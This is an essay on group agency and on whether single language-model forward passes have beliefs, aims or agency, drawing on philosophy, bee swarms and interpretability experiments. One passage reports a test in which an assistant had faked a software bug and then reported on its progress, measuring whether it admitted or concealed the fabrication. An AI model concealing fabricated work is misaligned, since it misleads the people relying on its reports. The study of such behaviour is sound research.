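Rovane's example is a philosophy department that has to design a PhD curriculum. If the staff simply argue and vote, their only answer to a student who asks why she must take a certain course is that the vote went that way. To have a better answer, the department must collect all the relevant considerations, whoever thought of them, and work out what they support together. The thoughts that go into this work belong to the department's point of view. A professor's thoughts about her marriage or her next book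 belong to another agent, which Rovane describes as "somewhat smaller than human size". She calls this division rational fragmentation and denies that it is a failing. She also gives up the word "member" because it suggests whole people.

Rovane (2014) had already used this to argue against List and Pettit, who treat groups as real agents while holding that each human being is a natural person. She thinks these two views don't fit together, because all agents, whatever their size, are products of effort and will. List and Pettit considered the idea that a person might contain several identities with their own voices, and found it "little short of comic".

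She allows one probable exception, Rousseau's general will. Rousseau imagined a political community that existed only to protect the life and liberty of its citizens. Each citizen could then pursue the community's ends as a means to her own and remain a single agent. An orchestra that plays music for its own sake is different. Its players may be glad it exists and do a lot to help it, but this doesn't give them its reasons for acting, just as a parent who helps a child master ballet doesn't thereby acquire a reason to master ballet.

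Christine Korsgaard's work suggests the objection that a human being has only one body to act with and so has to be unified, at least at any given moment. Rovane replies by citing the split-brain patients whom Thomas Nagel discussed. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, these patients soon moved about normally again. Even in experiments that fed different information to each side, they still tried to coordinate their movements, but they did so automatically, as other animals do. Rovane concludes that bodily unity doesn't amount to a commitment to weigh all one's reasons together. This seems right, but it shows only that a person's reasons could divide into separate points of view, not that they do when the person joins a department.

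The court gives some reason for doubt. Suppose judge 1 becomes convinced that a witness lied. Her conviction counts towards the court's finding, and it also leads her to cancel a dinner with the witness's brother. Does the conviction belong to the court or to the smaller agent who cancelled the dinner? Rovane finds it hard to see how one thought could belong to both, but it seems simpler to say that one woman has a belief and uses it for both purposes. Similarly, a judge who resigns over a verdict weighs the court's reasons against her conscience, so she must be able to consider both from a single point of view. Rovane could answer that the judge has by then stopped deliberating for the court, but people who stay often do the same weighing and decide the other way.

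Even if Rovane is right, her view is a middle position only in that her group agents don't need whole agents as parts. That counts against the compositional reading of the requirement, but the parts are still thoughts, and Rovane denies that a functionalist can capture thoughts of the relevant kind. A commitment differs from a causal disposition because someone can fail to live up to it and criticise herself for the failure, whereas a device that fails to return the right vote has merely malfunctioned. Rovane would therefore reject a court of vote-returning devices, however well it performed. She does allow that anything, including an electronic device, could be the site of an agent if the right commitments could arise there.

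### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

Some animals live in collectives whose members know little of what the collective is doing. When a honeybee colony divides in late spring, the old queen leaves with roughly ten thousand workers, and they hang in a cluster from a branch until they find a new home. The biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues have worked out much of how the swarm chooses one.

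A few hundred scout bees search the neighbourhood for hollow trees. A scout that finds one inspects it, flies back to the cluster and performs a waggle dance that indicates the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the more circuits she dances. Other scouts follow her directions, inspect the site, and may come back and dance for it too. After each trip a scout dances about fifteen fewer circuits than before, until she stops. A scout that begins with 90 circuits for a good site will dance 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15, or 315 in all. One that begins with 30 for a poor site will dance 30 and then 15, or 45 in all. A site that gets three times as many circuits at first therefore gets seven times as many in total, so recruits soon concentrate on the better sites. Scouts also butt their heads against bees that are dancing for a rival site, which makes the dancers stop sooner.

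The swarm prepares to leave when enough scouts are at one site. Once about ten to fifteen are visible outside an entrance, with others inside, returning scouts begin to make a high-pitched piping sound, and the rest of the swarm warms up its flight muscles. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this in 2004 by offering each of four swarms a single nest box on one occasion and five identical boxes close together on another. With five boxes the scouts spread out, so a quorum took longer to form at any one box, and piping and departure came much later. Swarms also tend to choose well. In an earlier experiment, four out of five swarms chose the one good box over four mediocre ones.

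Most scouts visit only one or two sites, so hardly any of them can compare the options, but the swarm still picks the best. A scout doesn't need to know there is a choice to make, let alone acquiesce in how the swarm makes it. The swarm is therefore good evidence that members need not share or understand the group's aim. It is much weaker evidence that they need not be agents, because a scout can assess a tree hole, remember the way back, and adjust her flight to the wind, which is at least as much as the bottle robot does.

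Seeley and his colleagues also compare the swarm with models of how a monkey's brain decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. In these models, populations of neurons gather evidence for each direction and inhibit one another until one population reaches a threshold. If the comparison holds, systems organised in much the same way can choose well whether their parts are bees or neurons, and nobody thinks that a single neuron has goals. But a mechanism that makes good choices isn't yet an agent. It would also have to connect to other states and actions, as it does in a monkey.

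### Stricter conditions on the whole

The philosopher Bryce Huebner is a functionalist who thinks that only some groups have minds. In *Macrocognition* (2014) he warns against attributing mental states to a group if it exists to carry out the aims of a few powerful or intelligent people, if its behaviour results from individuals following simple rules, or if it can do only the same sorts of things as its members.

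None of these warnings implies that the members must be agents, though the first could easily apply to the court of devices. If the ministry designed the devices to give the verdicts it wanted, we should explain the verdicts by the ministry's aims. Two of the warnings count little against a bee swarm, since the queen doesn't direct the search and the swarm compares sites that few scouts have compared. The warning about simple rules is harder to apply, because scouts follow fairly simple rules, but neurons arguably do too, and people still have beliefs. It seems to matter more whether the parts produce information that other parts use, and whether the result guides the whole in more than one kind of situation.

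Others look for what makes the whole a single thing. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that an agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and have norms by which that activity can go well or badly for it. Their enactive tradition models agency on living things. A cell's chemistry builds the membrane that keeps the chemistry together, and each process would run down without the others. A company might be an individual in a similar way. Sales pay the wages and rent that keep the workshop going, and the workshop produces the things to sell. The customers are outside this loop, though the company depends on them. Software could do any of the work inside the loop without breaking it.

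So the individuality criterion puts no restriction on members, but it is demanding in other ways. The bottle robot would fail because it does nothing to maintain itself. The court of devices would probably fail too, because it depends on the ministry for electricity, repairs and cases. Human courts also depend on ministries, so it may be hard to say where any court ends and the state begins. A bacterium would pass even if it had no beliefs. Enactivists and List therefore partly mean different things by "agent", and a system could be one kind of agent without being the other.

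### How much depends on the word "group"?

Suppose the last judge has gone, the extra programs are in place, and nobody operates the court from outside. Pettit reserves the term "group agency" for human beings, so he would have to call the court something else. List could describe it as an AI system that has moved from social hardware to mostly electronic hardware. They could give these different descriptions while agreeing about what the court can do. If it finds missing documents, corrects its mistakes and adapts to new kinds of case, both have reason to regard it as an agent, and whether it is still a group agent is mostly a question of terminology.

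Changing the label wouldn't settle Rovane's disagreement with them. She could know everything about how the court worked and still deny that it deliberated, because she thinks that reasons and commitments are more than causal dispositions. An enactivist might say that the court wasn't an agent because it didn't maintain itself, but it isn't clear how much of that dispute would remain once both sides had said what they meant by agency.

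Losing the last judge also makes a practical difference, whichever definition we use. List holds that people can share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly carry out its actions, authorise them or design the organisation. With no judges left, no one fills the first role. The ministry and the engineers still fill the other two, but no one on the bench can refuse to give a verdict she thinks is unjust.

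## Does a single forward pass have beliefs or aims?

The devices that replaced the judges only returned votes, so it was easy to deny that any of them had beliefs about the builder. A forward pass also returns only a probability for each possible next token, but it does a lot of computation first, and researchers can now read some of that computation and alter it to see what happens. List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on the two together. There is good evidence that passes represent things, but much weaker evidence that they have goals or act on them.

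### What researchers find inside a pass

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, when it writes verse. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "starving rabbit". As Anthropic explains in its summary, the second line had to rhyme and also make sense of someone grabbing a carrot. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model often picked the rhyme in advance and built the line towards it, although the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. The article also reports that "rabbit" was active inside the model early on, so a pass can contain a state that stands for a word several tokens away.

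Finding such a state doesn't prove that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond wouldn't represent the word. To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes to match.

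Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The researchers computed how a tiny change in the earlier vector affects the final one, averaged over positions and a thousand texts:

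$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns final vectors into scores gives one direction per token. The direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to write "spider" now or later. Researchers can look for this direction in a new pass whether or not the model goes on to write the word.

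The researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. The researchers then replaced the spider component with an ant component, left the rest of the vector unchanged, and let the pass continue. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty similar questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

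The method also works on rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the replacement also changed the word before the rhyme.

The researchers found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the spider direction simply contained a little of the number 8, so that swapping in "ant" also brought in a 6, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment on the work (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form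 a Global Workspace in Language Models*), found the experiments on intermediate steps especially convincing. He also replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from outside Anthropic, although the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts in that model.

### Do these states work like beliefs?

For a functionalist, a belief must play the right role, which includes serving many purposes. Someone who believes that it is raining may take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or warn a friend. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China in all three cases. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Countries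 did best and number words worst.

The swap did not affect every task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, their name for the representations that the lens picks out. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The swapped state therefore guided what the model reported and inferred, but not its continuation of the passage, which something else guided.

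People can show similar inconsistencies. Patients with blindsight, whose visual system is damaged, can guess better than chance where an object is while denying that they see it, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. The Spanish case also depends on an artificial intervention, without which the two states would agree. Still, the case suggests that a pass has no single view of its situation on which everything it does depends.

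The commentators disagree about how unified the workspace is. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream in which each influences the others. Perhaps representations useful in arithmetic and representations useful in storytelling become available by separate mechanisms and hardly interact. This matters for agency because an agent's beliefs have to bear on one another. A, B and C had a problem only because their verdicts on the bridge, the road and the conjunction had to be consistent.

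There is one sign that a pass can settle on a view. Gurnee and colleagues fed a model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the vectors changed more or less smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they were close to one country or the other and switched sharply between the two at a threshold.

### Stored knowledge and passing thoughts

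Believing something differs from having it in mind. A zoologist who is asleep still believes that spiders have eight legs. Language models have something corresponding to both. Nanda gives the example of the name "Michael Jordan". At the position of "Jordan", the network retrieves several facts, including basketball and Chicago, before any of them is needed. These facts are stored in the weights and retrieved into the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) draw the same distinction in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hypothesizing that activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false, while the weights encode more permanent knowledge.

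A pass can therefore contain something like the thought that Jordan played basketball. The knowledge behind this thought is in the weights, which are the same in every pass of every conversation. If we credit anything with the standing belief, it should presumably be the model.

Information from a conversation lasts differently, in the text and in the cache of keys and values computed from it. Suppose a user mentions that she is allergic to nuts and asks for a cake recipe twenty messages later. Each pass that helps to write the recipe can draw on her remark. If she then explains that the allergy is her brother's, later passes will draw on that too. But no single pass revises a belief. When a pass ends, the program keeps the new keys and values and can discard the rest of the activations. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache add that a model with fixed weights has no lasting memory of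 events.

A single forward pass can have a representation that plays part of the role of a belief, but it can't hold a belief over time or revise it in the light of new evidence. How much this matters depends on what we want from the concept of belief. A person who believed something for only a tenth of a second would still have believed it, but we would say so because she could have gone on believing it. Butlin and his co-authors raise a similar uncertainty about experience. If language models were conscious, each pass might be conscious separately, or a whole conversation might have one continuous stream of experience.

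### How much can one pass work out?

A single forward pass can do nontrivial work, which makes it worth asking whether its states resemble beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it wrote only the answer, 49. At the last position of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

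In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy out a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In a third test, the model had to count the characters in a line, put the number into words and give the first letter. For a line of 46 characters it answered F. When the researchers changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties, it answered S.

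According to Nanda, the best models can do arithmetic with two or three dependent steps in a single pass. The network has a fixed number of layers and uses each once per pass, so if every step needs the result of the one before, a long enough calculation will run out of layers. The model then has to write an intermediate result as a token, which later passes can read. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, suppressing the workspace did much less harm to performance on school maths problems when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They infer that the written steps hold some of the intermediate results that the workspace would otherwise hold.

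A model that answers without writing out its reasoning may still use several passes. A ten-token answer takes ten passes, and later passes can use what earlier ones computed, through the cache, even when the text doesn't record it. The clearest test of a single pass is therefore a question whose whole answer is the first token after the prompt, as in the sum above.

A pocket calculator can do harder sums than these, so their difficulty isn't evidence of agency. How the network gets its answers is more informative. A look-up table has no intermediate representation of a spider that could be replaced with one of an ant to change the answer to 6. The swaps suggest that a pass combines intermediate results, so Pettit's reason for denying agency to look-up trees doesn't obviously apply to it.

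### Do the training signals give a pass an aim?

Training is the obvious place to look for a pass's goals. In pretraining, the usual penalty for the prediction of one token is

$$-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

with the natural logarithm. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 gets 0.11.

Although each prediction gets its own score, a pass may aim at more than the next token, because predicting one token well often requires anticipating later ones. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a researcher who worked on Anthropic's 2025 study gives the example of asking a model what to call someone who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", the model needs to anticipate "astronomer". Training also adjusts computations at earlier positions to help with later predictions, because those predictions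 depend on the earlier computations through attention.

Reinforcement learning scores the answer as a whole. The model writes an answer, and a person or a program rates it. In the simplest version, the program changes the weights in the direction

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole answer and each term is the change that would make one of its tokens more likely. Suppose the nineteen-token chain for 27 + 48 ends in 75 and earns a reward of 1. The update then favours all nineteen tokens equally, including a "so" that made no difference. Over many answers, the tokens that tend to lead to correct results gain the most.

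Reinforcement learning that rewards a whole answer instead of each token is like replacing piecework with a team bonus. But workers can want a bonus, whereas a forward pass never receives the reward, even as an input. After the answer is finished, the training program uses the reward to change the weights, which affects only later passes. So reinforcement learning shapes passes to contribute to a result many tokens away without giving any of them a stake in it.

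Shaping of this kind can give something a function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy theories that require representations to come from a selective process. But something can have a function without having a goal, as the heart does when it pumps blood without wanting to.

### Forecasts and intentions

The planned rhyme is a better candidate for a goal, since it concerns a word the model hasn't written yet and influences the words that lead up to it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, his mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list.

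The state representing "light" in the soldier poem seems to be either a forecast, like the detective's list, or a plan, like the shopper's, depending on what the surrounding program does with the output. During pretraining it would be a forecast, because someone else has written the poem and the network predicts how it will end. If the line ends in "fight", the prediction was wrong. When the model writes its own poem, the same state helps bring about the ending. The network can perform the same computation in both cases, since a pass has no access to the loop around it.

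Someone could reply that "light" already affects the next word within the pass, by favouring "morning" over "coming". But a good forecaster who expected a stranger's line to end in "light" would also think "morning" more likely.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to a choice. The prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching before it answered with a single letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping those states between the two prompts reversed the answer each time. A representation of what happened led to a strategy, and the strategy led to a choice, before the first token of the answer. List's trip to the kitchen has a similar structure, except that his wish for tea was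 his own, whereas here the prompt supplied the feelings and the options.

Lasting preferences would have to come from training. The researchers found that the workspace already existed in a model that had only been pretrained, but it did not reflect any particular point of view. After the model was trained as an assistant, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the workspace while the model was still processing the user's message.

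They also showed that such states can affect conduct. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, in situations where an assistant had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the workspace directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

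States like these guide behaviour much as a person's values do, so they are the best evidence of something motivational inside a pass. But training put the disposition into the weights, so every pass of that model has it and no pass can acquire or abandon it. If honesty is an aim here, it more plausibly belongs to the model, or to the assistant character the model produces, than to a pass.

### Is producing probabilities an action?

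A forward pass determines the next token if the sampler always takes the most probable one, but it determines only the probabilities if the sampler draws at random. Suppose a pass gives "light" a probability of 0.7 and "fight" 0.3, and the sampler draws "fight". It would be odd to say that the pass chose "fight".

But leaving something to chance can be part of an action. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants, going to the winning one is still something she does. She sees how the coin lands, though, and could refuse to go. A forward pass ends before the next token is drawn, so it can't respond to the result.

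List's condition about interacting with one's surroundings more naturally suggests that an agent affects its surroundings and then takes account of what happened, which requires at least two passes. On a weaker reading, a single pass meets the condition, because its internal states determine the probabilities, and these affect the text. A person who presses a button and dies at once also acts without learning the result, but she was already an agent before she pressed it and could have done other things.

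Dehaene and Naccache point out that activity in the human workspace sustains itself through loops between brain regions, whereas a forward pass runs in one direction and only responds to its input. They think the succession of layers might partly make up for this. They also point out that a model does have a loop while it writes, because each token it produces feeds into the next pass.

### Sloan's one-word oracles

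Sloan identifies the model with the forward pass, and would resist the idea that a pass is only a fragment of something that acts. He considers the objection that passes are like honeybees, which make sense only as parts of a swarm, so studying one alone would teach us little about how bees live. He replies that a pass, unlike a bee, is coherent and useful by itself. If some authority restricted language models to one-token answers, people would still consult them as "terse oracles". People run passes in sequence because they want essays and programs, not because a pass depends on the others.

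He also denies that planning counts against his view. Predicting the next token well requires some idea of what will come later, so foresight is part of a single pass's task. The experiments on rhymes and on "An astronomer" support this.

His argument is about where the model is, and it doesn't establish that a pass is an agent. A thermometer is coherent and useful after a single reading, but it has no aims. A scout bee that has lost her swarm would make a poor oracle, but she can still pursue an aim, flying around an obstacle to look for another tree. A pass is also self-sufficient only for questions it can answer within its fixed number of layers. Longer problems need the sequence that Sloan attributes to human wishes.

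Sloan tried to question single passes. He sent models a prompt that told them they were one forward pass and asked whether their experience was positive or negative. They had to answer with L or M, and he varied the order of the options and which letter stood for which answer. He asked each of the leading commercial models about a thousand times, and they answered "positive" every time. Smaller models gave more mixed results. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt, and Sloan was not confident that the commercial services were returning the first token of a single pass. Training to please users could explain the answers just as well as a pleasant experience could.

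Still, giving the same answer whichever letter stands for it is a stable pattern, and Pettit's robustness test looks for stability across varied conditions. But each query was a different pass, so the pattern belongs to the network that ran a thousand times. If a forward pass is one particular run, it has one input and one output, and varying the circumstances means starting another run. If "the forward pass" means the function that all the runs compute, it may well be robust. But each model has only one such function, so on this reading the nineteen steps of the sum don't give us nineteen candidate members.

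Pettit's robot can check and adjust its approach as it goes, but a single forward pass can't. This is so even if that pass could have had a different prompt, just as the robot could have faced a different bottle. Suppose the sampler draws an unlikely word in the soldier poem, so that "morning light" no longer fits. A later pass may find another way to the rhyme, but the pass that planned the original line has ended and can't correct it, so any persistence belongs to the series of passes.

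### Beliefs and desires in the chatbot

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they treat representation and action separately. They examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: internal states must carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selective process. They argue that language models meet all five.

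Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a separate program to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Othello has far too many possible positions for the model to have memorised them, so it had apparently computed the state of the board from the moves.

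They also reject the sceptical arguments that models can't refer to the world because they have only encountered text, that they merely predict words, and that they rely on memorised material and shortcuts. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they are more cautious about whether models have these. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They think its behaviour in games suggests planning but is not decisive.

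They say that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, and that questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built by sampling from it. The representations they discuss are activations, which arise within passes, so their arguments support attributing representations to single passes. Their evidence of action, however, comes from what a chatbot does over many tokens. Even if someone accepted all their arguments for representation and was also convinced that chatbots have desires, it wouldn't follow that a single pass has desires, because the chatbot could have them as a result of how its passes follow one another.

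### Which definitions of agency does a pass meet?

Dennett's test is probably the easiest for a pass to meet. If we suppose the model wants to rhyme with "night" and knows what soldiers do, we can make a decent guess at its next word. But the same supposition explains the whole line, including how later words make up for unexpected ones, so it is more useful applied to the model than to one pass. A follower of Dennett could call the pass a minimal agent or decide that the model is the better thing to interpret.

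Whether a single forward pass meets List's three conditions for agency depends on how strictly we read them. A pass represents things, and states such as "switch" could count as motivational if we don't ask where the preference came from. If affecting the text counts as interaction, the pass meets all three conditions. It fails on stricter readings, which require the states to last or the agent to respond to what it has done. The generous reading also makes a thermostat an agent, since it registers the temperature, has a setting and switches the heating on. In one respect the thermostat is closer to being an agent than the pass is, because it keeps checking the room.

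A forward pass fails Pettit's test for agency because it doesn't pursue anything through changing circumstances. It also fails Rovane's, since an agent in her sense must be able to fall short of its commitments and criticise itself for it. A reasoning chain can contain the words "that's wrong" and a correction, but the pass that made the error has no part in correcting it. A pass also falls far short of the enactivist standard, because it does nothing to keep itself going and ends after a few dozen milliseconds whether its prediction was good or bad.

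## Can forward passes be team-mates or committee members?

The limits of a single forward pass don't rule out a likeness between a reasoning chain and a group of people. A pass can't take back a bad word once the sampler has drawn it, but a relay runner can't rerun her leg either, and her team may still win. The likeness also depends on how the contributions fit together. Each relay runner takes over where the last one stopped, whereas committee members each form a view and a procedure combines the views.

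### What a relay runner brings

The runner on the third leg of a relay knows there is a race, which team she is in and how far she has to run. She wants the team to win. As the second runner approaches, she starts running so that he can pass her the baton at speed, and if he is limping she waits for him.

In a reasoning chain, the baton would be the text so far. The pass that leads to "75" at the end of the sum 27 + 48 receives the prompt and the first eighteen tokens of the answer, and the sampler uses its output to add a nineteenth. But a real baton contains no information, and the runner knows about the race before she receives it. A pass, by contrast, gets everything specific to this sum from the text, and everything general, such as how to carry a digit, from the weights. The cache contains more than the text does, but the network could recompute all of it from the text.

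The runner's aim is harder to match, since there is little evidence that a single pass has an aim of its own. A pass also does not prepare for the handover or decide whether to accept it, because the program starts it when the next token arrives. The closest it comes is producing output that fits what came before.

It is also unclear how many runners there are, because every pass uses the same weights. If the runner is the network, one athlete runs all nineteen legs, which would not normally count as a relay. If each pass is a runner, there are nineteen runners, identical except for the baton they receive.

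### When another model takes over

Researchers have made the comparison more literal by having one model start a solution and a different one finish it. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 5,000 problems from MATH, a collection of school and college mathematics problems. The starters were Google's Gemma 3 4B (4B means 4 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the finishers were smaller models from the same two families. The researchers cut each solution where the starter's accumulated log-probability reached 25%, 50% and 75% of its total. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

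| Starter (score alone) | Finisher (score alone) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B (68.1) | Gemma 1B (36.3) | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 4B (68.1) | Llama 8B (47.8) | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 70B (60.8) | Gemma 1B (36.3) | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B (60.8) | Llama 8B (47.8) | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that handovers work better within a family, but the strength of the model that finishes explains these scores better than family does. Llama 8B solves more problems alone than Gemma 1B, and it finished more problems correctly at every cut, even when Gemma had written the start. Gemma 1B gained more over its solo score than Llama 8B did, whichever family had written the start.

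Starting from a stronger model's partial solution could also lower accuracy. Llama 8B solved 47.8% of the problems by itself, but only 42.2% when it continued from the first quarter of Llama 70B's solution. This is possibly because the prompt placed the partial solution in the user's message, directly after the question, so Llama 8B may not have treated it as its own unfinished work.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what a model gains from another model's written reasoning. Three stronger open models wrote reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Four weaker models then received increasing portions of it in ten steps. With the complete reasoning, the weaker models came on average within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic.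 This was a large improvement on AIME, where the weaker models alone solved 16% to 46% of the problems and the stronger ones solved 70% to 84%.

Much of that could be copying. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of the AIME runs that became correct did so only after the correct answer had appeared in the text. But when they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of such runs became correct before it appeared. The researchers looked at 494 AIME cases in which the weaker model had failed without help and succeeded before the text contained the answer. The text supplied a useful approach in 235 cases and intermediate results in 234, and the other 25 were unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

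Picking up someone else's work also involves noticing when it is no good. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted models' correct reasoning with a passage that the same model had written about a different question. On mathematics questions that all fifteen models always solved when left alone, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker solvers, recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest, recovered 33.4% of the time. The interruption was in the model's own style, so unfamiliar writing can't explain the failures.

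They also gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning on questions that the weaker models could hardly ever solve. With this help, none of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics questions that had been too hard for all of them. This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose 494 cases were all successes. A good start helps some models solve some problems, but it doesn't make a weak model a strong one.

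Engineers already use handovers to save computation. *RelayGen* (2026) describes a system that switches between a large and a small model between segments of the reasoning and keeps most of the large model's accuracy. In *RelayLLM* (2026), the small model can write a command that calls the large one. The program running the models then pauses the small model, removes the command from the text, and has the large model write the next few tokens before the small one resumes. This is more like a deliberate handover than anything in the ordinary loop.

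So a text can carry enough information for another model to continue the reasoning, and a relay between models with different strengths has more in common with a team than nineteen runs of one network do. But in most of these experiments each model wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token took a forward pass, so each model's contribution was the product of many passes.

### Does it matter whose baton it is?

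A runner can tell her team's baton from a rival's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested something similar by measuring the entropy of models' predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69, with natural logarithms, if it divides its probability equally between two. Five chat models read answers to the same twenty prompts. Each predicted the next token with lower entropy in its own answers than in those of any other model. The gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 for models of around 70 billion weights, and absent at around 2 billion. A model that had only been pretrained showed no such gap.

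The program doesn't pass on the probabilities that earlier passes computed, but the network seems able to partly reconstruct them. G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's earlier prediction, and changing this representation changed the entropy of the output. If the network keeps assigning low probabilities to someone else's words, its predictions become less certain.

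This makes the passes less like strangers who happen to share a text. A later pass responds differently depending on whether the earlier words are the kind its own network would have produced. However, the models in this comparison were reading finished answers, so they registered the likely origin of the text. Sloan's claim that a pass can't detect whether it is inside the loop could still be true.

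### One sentence with two authors

We can find a relay in which each leg is a single token by looking at how companies speed up their models. *Speculative Decoding* (2026), which measured how well speculative decoding works in practice, describes it as a popular technique for this. Modular's *Speculative decoding* explains that a small "draft" model proposes several tokens and a large "target" model checks them all in parallel. The program keeps the accepted tokens and repeats from there. This saves time because a large model can process five existing tokens in parallel much faster than it can write five in turn.

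Suppose the next word in the soldier poem must be "light" or "fight". The small model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. In the standard version, the program always accepts a proposed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small one did, so it always accepts "fight". It accepts "light" with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and otherwise replaces it with a token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one did, which here can only be "fight". The final probabilities are therefore exactly the large model's, with 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for "light" and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 for "fight".

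Most of the words in an answer may therefore come from the small model, even though each possible answer is as probable as it would be if the large model had generated it alone. A judge who signs an opinion her clerk drafted is in a similar position, but she reads the draft and takes responsibility for it. In the models' case, a program compares two numbers and sometimes draws a third at random. Nothing here corresponds to Pettit's acquiescence, although engineers say the large model "accepts" a token.

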